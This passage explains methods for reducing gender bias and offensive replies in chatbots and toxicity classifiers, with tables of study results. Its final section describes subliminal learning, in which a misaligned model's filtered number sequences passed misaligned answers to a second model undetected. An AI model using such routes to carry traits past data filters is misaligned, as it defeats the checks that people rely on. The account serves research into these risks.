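A safety classifier flagged as offensive 14.25% of the original chatbot's replies, 10.37% of those from the chatbot trained with all three methods, and 13.0% of the human replies. People also held conversations with both chatbots, with the new one set to avoid gendered words. Judges found the new chatbot's gender harder to guess but rated the two equally engaging. The study reports the fall in offensive replies only for all three methods together, so it provides no evidence that swapping alone makes a chatbot less toxic.

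Liu and colleagues tested swapping alone and got the opposite result. They trained small chatbots on conversations from Twitter and from a film forum on Reddit, then sent each one 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in gendered words. The table shows the share of replies that counted as offensive.

| Training method | Twitter, about men | Twitter, about women | Reddit, about men | Reddit, about women |
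|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 17.5% | 22.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Swapped copies added | 30.8% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Paired words given similar representations | 24.1% | 24.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 17.8% |

Swapping narrowed the gap on Twitter and widened it on Reddit, and it increased offensive replies about both sexes on both platforms. Liu and colleagues do not explain the increase. The chatbots trained with swapped copies gave much less varied replies, often the same dull answer to both versions of a message. With so little variety, one common reply that the classifier labeled offensive could raise the rate considerably.

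The third row shows why equal treatment is not enough. This method pushed the model's internal representations of words such as "he" and "she" together until it gave almost identical replies to both versions. On Reddit, the rate of offensive replies became exactly the same for both sexes, but it was more than twice the original rate for men.

The last method, developed by Liu and colleagues, tries to remove prejudice without removing all mention of gender. A separate model first learns to split a reply into harmless signs of gender, such as the word "actress", and everything else. One classifier then predicts from the harmless signs whether the conversation is about a man or a woman, and a second predicts it from the rest. The researchers train the chatbot so that the first classifier succeeds and the second fails, because if the chatbot were ruder about women, the second could use the rudeness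 as a clue. The method reduced offensive replies and made replies more varied. But it changes the training objective and not only the data, and the researchers tested it on small, old-fashioned networks.

The gender markers have better evidence behind them. The Facebook researchers who trained BlenderBot to use non sequiturs also fine-tuned it with the four markers:

| Marker chosen while in use | Flagged replies on Reddit conversations | Flagged replies in small talk |
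|---|---|---|
| No markers (ordinary BlenderBot) | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Neither female nor male words | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Female words only | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Male words only | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Both | 9.6% | 2.1% |

Only the neutral marker made a large difference, so the benefit came from avoiding gendered words, not from the extra training. Judges found the neutral version exactly as engaging as ordinary BlenderBot. Under provocation, however, its OK rate was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary BlenderBot, a difference of one acceptable reply in 180. Gendered words may be common in the rude replies that Reddit conversations prompt, and people can easily provoke a chatbot into offensive replies that don't contain them.

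These results suggest that the markers contributed more than the swapped copies to the improvement on LIGHT, although the models and data were too different for this to be certain. The neutral marker is also limited, because a chatbot that avoids gendered words does not treat men and women better when it does talk about them, and it may sound odd to a user who wants to talk about her mother. The word list used for LIGHT also left out "hag" and "wench", so a reply containing either could still count as neutral.

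### Swaps that use the context

Tokpo and Calders trained a model to do the swapping, so that it could handle names and words missing from the list. They created its training examples by swapping words with a list and then repairing the results automatically. One language model found words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" in a list of degrees, and another replaced them. A classifier then discarded any text whose apparent gender had not changed. In a sentence about a child's love of music, the finished model correctly changed "he" to "she" and "Mark" to "Helen", while the word list changed the pronoun but not the name.

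The learned swaps read more naturally on average, but they could change the facts. In one biography, a Bachelor of Nursing became a Master of Nursing. The simpler word-list method also worked slightly better for toxicity detection, despite its clumsy sentences. The researchers deliberately built a set of comments in which most toxic ones were about women, then compared classifiers trained on different versions. The share of toxic comments caught differed between the sexes by 94 percentage points with the original data, 3.9 with the learned swaps and 2.1 with the best word list. The difference in false alarms was also smaller with the word list.

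Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address a different drawback of fine-tuning on swapped sentences, which is that it can make a model worse at ordinary language. They attribute this to the sentences being too simple and too unlike the model's pretraining text. They start with an ordinary swap, then use Llama-3-8B to rewrite the sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of sentences that are most ambiguous to the smaller model they want to correct.

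To measure ambiguity, they generate several rephrasings of a sentence and group those with the same meaning. If the groups are C_1 to C_k and x is the sentence, its semantic entropy is approximately

SE(x) = −(1/k) Σ_j log p(C_j | x)

If every rephrasing has the same meaning, that group has a probability of 1 and the entropy is 0. With two equally likely meanings, the entropy is 0.69.

The table compares the methods on two older models. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

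| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT, ordinary swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, context-aware swaps | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, context-aware swaps | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The new method recovered about 90% of BERT's lost language ability and 72% of GPT-2's. The further reduction in bias was small, and on a second test of stereotypes GPT-2 did slightly better with ordinary swaps. Parihar and colleagues did not measure toxicity. They considered only two genders, as did the other studies of swapping. Dialects would be even harder to swap, because replacing words from a list does not convert grammar.

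### Synthetic examples for the classifier

Developers can also correct the classifier before using it to select a chatbot's training data. As with over-refusal, they can add harmless examples that contain the misleading words. In the earlier example, adding 80 harmless comments containing "gay" would lower the toxic share of comments with that word from 90% to 50%.

In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce such examples. Their dataset, ToxiGen, contains 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They showed GPT-3 several examples of the kind of statement they wanted and had it write more. For some statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would misjudge. Most of the toxic statements contain no swearing or slurs, so a classifier has to learn more than a list of words. Further training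 on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers on three sets of human-written text.

In 2023, Casula and Tonelli tested generated examples on four English datasets of offensive language and found that they did not reliably help classifiers and had unpredictable effects on the classifiers' bias towards particular words. A year later, Casula and colleagues had language models paraphrase real posts, then annotated 3,500 of the results by hand. Classifiers trained on the paraphrases performed better on text from other sources. But the paraphrases contained far fewer references to some identity groups, and fewer cases of hatred aimed at several identities at once. A classifier's overall accuracy could therefore improve even though it was trained on fewer examples about the people it was supposed to protect.

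The difference may arise because ToxiGen specified the group and asked for both harmless and toxic statements about it, while a paraphrasing model could drop details. Developers who generate data for a classifier should at least count how often each group appears in the harmless and the toxic examples.

### What the writing model passes on

Synthetic data also reproduces the tendencies of the model that wrote it, including a uniform style. The chatbot that learned to apologise relied on a few stock sentences, and another chatbot trained on its replies would start with even less variety. Nearly all the synthetic replies might also be in standard English, especially if a reward model chose them.

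In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of people. Some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left, and the models reflected the views of certain groups poorly, including people over 65. If a chatbot is trained on thousands of such a model's replies to contentious remarks, it may pick up the model's political leanings as well as its politeness. A toxicity filter would not catch this, because the replies are polite.

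Filters may also miss traits with no visible trace in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls in its answers and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the required format and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers called this subliminal learning. In another experiment, they used a misaligned model to generate the numbers and also removed those with bad associations, such as 666, but the second model still gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions.

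This happens because the two models share parameters. Let θ be the parameters of the original model and θ + δ those of the first model, which has the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved that, if δ is small and the second model starts from θ, one small training step on the first model's output cannot move the second model's parameters away from the first model's, and in general moves them closer, whatever the text is about. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

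The experiments did not test prejudice against a dialect or a minority, but the proof is not limited to harmless preferences. This makes it harder to choose a model to write safe replies, because models tend to learn best from text written by themselves or closely related models, and hidden traits are most likely to pass through a filter in those same cases.
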